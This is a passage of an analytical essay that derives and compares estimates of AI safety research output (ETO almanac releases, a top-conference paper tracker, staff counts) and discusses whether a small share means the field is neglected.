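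4.15^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 0.33, or 33% a year.

At that rate the count doubles every ln 2 / ln 1.33 ≈ 2.4 years. Using six steps by mistake would give annual growth of 27%. The next release covered 2018–2023, with about 45,000 articles and growth of 312%, again about 33% a year.

The two totals cover windows with five years in common, so an increase of half between them doesn't mean that yearly output rose by half. If nothing else changed, the extra 15,000 articles are the difference between the 2023 and 2017 counts, which is a poor measure of growth from 2022 to 2023.

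ETO put safety at about 2% of AI research in both windows, but a six-year average can hide a rise within the window. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that researchers published about 1.2 million AI articles between 2017 and 2022, and that yearly output grew 121%, or about 17% a year. The yearly number of safety articles grew by a factor of 4.15 while that of all AI articles grew by a factor of 2.21, so safety's yearly share rose by a factor of 4.15 / 2.21, or about 1.9.

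If AI safety publications and all AI publications both grew at steady rates, the safety share rose from about 1.7% in 2017 to 3.2% in 2022. The average share over those years is 30,000 / 1.2 million, or 2.5%, slightly above the 2% ETO reports. Classifier errors could have made the rise look smaller or larger than it was.

Safety also grew faster than the other AI topics ETO compared it with over those years. Computer vision grew 121%, natural language processing 104% and robotics 54%.

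### ETO's 2026 release

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* moved the period covered to 2019–2024. The new country tables contain enough data to derive world totals. ETO did not publish the results below, which are estimates calculated from rounded percentages.

ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation, and gives this as 21% of all safety articles. That implies a total of about 56,000, or between 55,000 and 57,700 allowing for rounding of the percentage. The Chinese figures, 6,772 articles and 12%, imply nearly the same total. In a separate table of the most-cited tenth of articles, 1,643 American articles make up 30%, which implies about 5,500 articles in the top tenth and 55,000 in all.

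ETO lists 459,932 AI articles with Chinese authors, or 25% of all AI articles, which implies a total of about 1.84 million. As a rough check, ETO also says the nearly 200,000 articles applying AI to medicine are roughly 10% of AI research, which would make the total a little under 2 million. Dividing 56,000 by 1.84 million gives a safety share of about 3%.

The change from 2% to 3% between releases doesn't show that the share rose, because ETO updated its data sources and the model that matches authors to organisations in October 2025. The American figures suggest that this update affected the counts. American authors had about 12,000 safety articles in the first release (40% of 30,000), 13,500 in the second (30% of 45,000) and 11,829 in the third. The third window drops 2018 and adds 2024, so if the collection hadn't changed, the total could fall only if Americans published less in 2024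 than in 2018. But their output grew 66% between 2019 and 2024. Most likely, the new release credits fewer of the same articles to American organisations.

Comparisons within one release are safer. The shares here are again derived:

| 2019–2024 | Safety articles | Share of the country's AI articles | Growth in safety articles | Growth in AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
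| China | 6,772 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

Nine countries appear in ETO's top ten for both AI safety research and AI research, and in all nine, safety publications grew faster than AI publications. This is better evidence that safety's share is rising than the change from 2% to 3%, because every comparison uses the same version of the collection. The American and Chinese shares are close to the 5% and 1% that Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported from ETO's first release.

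India's growth rate looks so high mainly because its count started so low. With steady growth, the count would have risen from about 65 articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024. On the same assumption, China would have had about 2,100 safety articles in 2024 and the United States about 2,500, a much smaller gap than the six-year totals suggest. The counts include only English-language articles, so ETO urges particular caution with Chinese figures. ETO also warns that the latest two years in its corpus may be materially incomplete, so growth measured up to 2024 is probably somewhat too low. The shares should be less affected, because missing articles lower both the safety count and the AI count.

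### The conference tracker

The tracker's yearly counts are much smaller, and they grow much faster:

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Growth in safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 189% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 19% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 55% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 110% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 266% |
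| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 101% |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | not comparable |

The 2026 count excludes one of the three conferences but is still higher than the 2025 count. The safety shares are easier to compare because the tracker's makers found similar shares at all three conferences.

Between 2019 and 2025, the last complete year, the number of safety papers rose 83-fold, partly because the conferences grew. They accepted 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, and safety's share of those papers was 18 times as large (4.5 × 18 is about 83, allowing for rounding). An 83-fold rise is about 6.4 doublings. The conferences' growth accounts for 2.2 of them and safety's larger share for 4.2.

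The 83-fold figure depends heavily on the 2019 count of nine papers. If the model had labelled three more papers as safety that year, the rise would be 62-fold, and with three fewer it would be 124-fold. Measured from 2020, it is 29-fold. The annual growth rate varies much less because it spreads the same error over several years. It is 109% from 2019 to 2025, between 99% and 123% if the 2019 count is off by up to three, and 96% if the series starts in 2020. "Roughly doubling every year" is therefore a better summary than any of the multiples, though the count more than tripled in 2024.

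The tracker's 6.1% for 2025 is close to Silva's 6.4%, though the two counts use similar definitions and cover some of the same conferences.

### How 2%, 3% and 8.3% fit together

ETO's 2% covers 2017–2022 or 2018–2023, the derived 3% covers 2019–2024, and the tracker's 8.3% covers 2026 alone. The choice of years matters a great deal because the share is rising so fast. Over 2019–2024, the tracker found 585 safety papers among 31,566, or 1.9%. This is lower than ETO's share for the same years, as expected from the tracker's narrower definition.

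ETO's total of 56,000 is still about 96 times the other total of 585, mostly because ETO covers about 58 times as many AI publications. Its safety share is also about 1.6 times as high. ETO's broader definition presumably explains much of the higher share, but the two collections also contain different kinds of papers. Three elite machine-learning conferences publish little of the applied work that makes up much of ETO's corpus, such as the 1,834 AI articles from the State Grid Corporation of China.

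None of these figures is the safety share of AI research in general. The tracker's 8.3% is the best guide to how much attention the leading machine-learning conferences now give to frontier safety. ETO's figures are better for the broad subject across all English-language research, but they lag by at least two years.

### Who writes the new papers

The tracker's makers also searched the affiliations and acknowledgements in the safety papers for links to any of a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text the makers could retrieve.

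Nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but the larger numbers show the same trend. Across all years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a link. Excluding 2026, the figure is about 450 of 1,350, or a third, which leaves about 150 of 950, or 16%, for 2026. The makers describe the safety organisations' share as slightly shrinking, but on these figures it has roughly halved. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is too few to change this result much. Newer organisations missing from their list could have a larger effect.

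The safety organisations are publishing more, but most of the growth comes from outside them. Of the roughly 945 papers added between 2019 and 2026, about 800 had no link to a tracked organisation or funder. ETO's broader collection is even less concentrated. Its largest producer of safety articles in 2019–2024, Carnegie Mellon University, published 646, a little over 1% of the total.

Some safety topics have become ordinary machine learning. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, arXiv papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because it had become standard practice and stopped being a safety topic. The tracker probably still counts some such papers as safety. Its second-largest subfield is "alignment training", with 457 papers, and growth there may reflect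 demand for better chatbots as much as concern about AI risk.

### Papers and people

The number of people working on safety has grown much more slowly than the number of conference papers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. An earlier estimate put the 2022 figures at 300 and 100. McAleese's fitted curves give annual growth of 21% for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff.

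The 21% is probably too low because McAleese, to save effort, assumed that every organisation had its present number of staff from the year it was founded. This inflates the totals for early years. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety staff in 2010. The two separate estimates for technical staff, 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025, imply growth of 26% a year, but McAleese listed more organisations the second time, which biases that figure upward.

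Over the same three years, the tracker's safety papers rose from 48 to 744, more than 15-fold. If the people McAleese counted had written them all, the number of papers per person at these conferences would have risen nearly eightfold. It's more plausible that McAleese's count left out most of the authors. A researcher at CHAI objected in the comments that McAleese was measuring employment at AI safety organisations, and so missed academics who work on safety without using the label. The same commenter put CHAI's own technical staff at 18, where McAleese had 10. McAleese accepted the general point. The mismatch is even clearer with ETO's broad count, which averages over 9,000 articles a year for 2019–2024, since 600 people can't have written most of those.

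Safety's share of research staff can also fall while its share of papers rises. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and guessed that the capabilities field as a whole was growing by 30–40% a year. If that is right, dedicated safety staff may have become a smaller fraction of AI researchers while safety papers became a larger fraction of conference papers. The guess is rough, though, and many of OpenAI's employees aren't researchers.

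### Does a small share mean neglect?

ETO called safety research "still a drop in the bucket" in the title of its second release. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues cited a similar figure, 1–3% of AI publications, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; published in *Science* in 2024) to argue that humanity devotes vast resources to making AI more powerful and far less to making it safe. They called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The 1–3% comes from CSET and ETO, so it is not independent support for ETO's 2%.

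The 1–3% figure is also out of date for the leading conferences, where safety's share rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026, according to the tracker. Anyone who cites 1–3% as the current level of attention should at least say which literature they mean.

A rising share doesn't refute the charge of neglect, though, since a field can grow quickly and still be much too small. Semafor attributed a different reply to people who think the risks of AI are overblown. They argue that 30,000 safety papers sounds like a lot for such a young technology, and that few people can have written about car safety before the Model T. But ETO's definition is so broad that its total is weak evidence of enough work on the loss of human control, one of the main dangers that Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

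The denominator is also a problem. A paper on training a program to read medical scans counts as AI research and so lowers the safety share, but it does nothing to make advanced AI more dangerous. ETO counts more than three times as many medical AI articles as safety articles. But companies do much of the work that makes frontier models more capable, and they publish little of it. Their unpublished safety work is missing as well. The share of papers could therefore be well above or below the share of effort that matters for the argument.

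The biggest gap is that no one has shown what share would be enough. Gan (2026) explains in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that the answer depends on how much protection a given amount of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan models a company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without delaying its AI by more than a year. In an illustrative scenario, the company has 30 months in total and would need about 17 months of safety research using all its computing power. If safety research were half as productive, it would need about 34 months, and no division of its computing power could satisfy both limits. If research were several times more productive, a fairly small share might be enough.

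The proposed targets are therefore judgements, and they use different units. Bengio and colleagues want a third of research budgets. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose estimates Gan uses, gives 25% of computing power as an example of a minimum for published safety research. Neither figure can be compared directly with 3% or 8.3% of papers, because a theoretical paper may need almost no computing power and an experiment on a frontier model may need a great deal.

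Historical comparisons don't settle it either. When a commenter contrasted McAleese's 1,100 staff with the hundreds of thousands of people in green jobs in the UK, McAleese replied that the Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people but the law of gravitation needed only one, and that a few thousand talented people could probably make progress on a major technical problem. The commenter answered that having too few people would be a much worse mistake than having too many. That is a reasonable argument for expanding the field under uncertainty, but it depends on the stakes and would apply at almost any share.

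The case that safety research is neglected is stronger for particular topics. Interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming make up 73% of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers. Over eight years, it includes only 34 papers on scheming and deception, and 5 on "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the behaviour. A funder would still want to check preprints and company reports before concluding that hardly anyone works on these topics.
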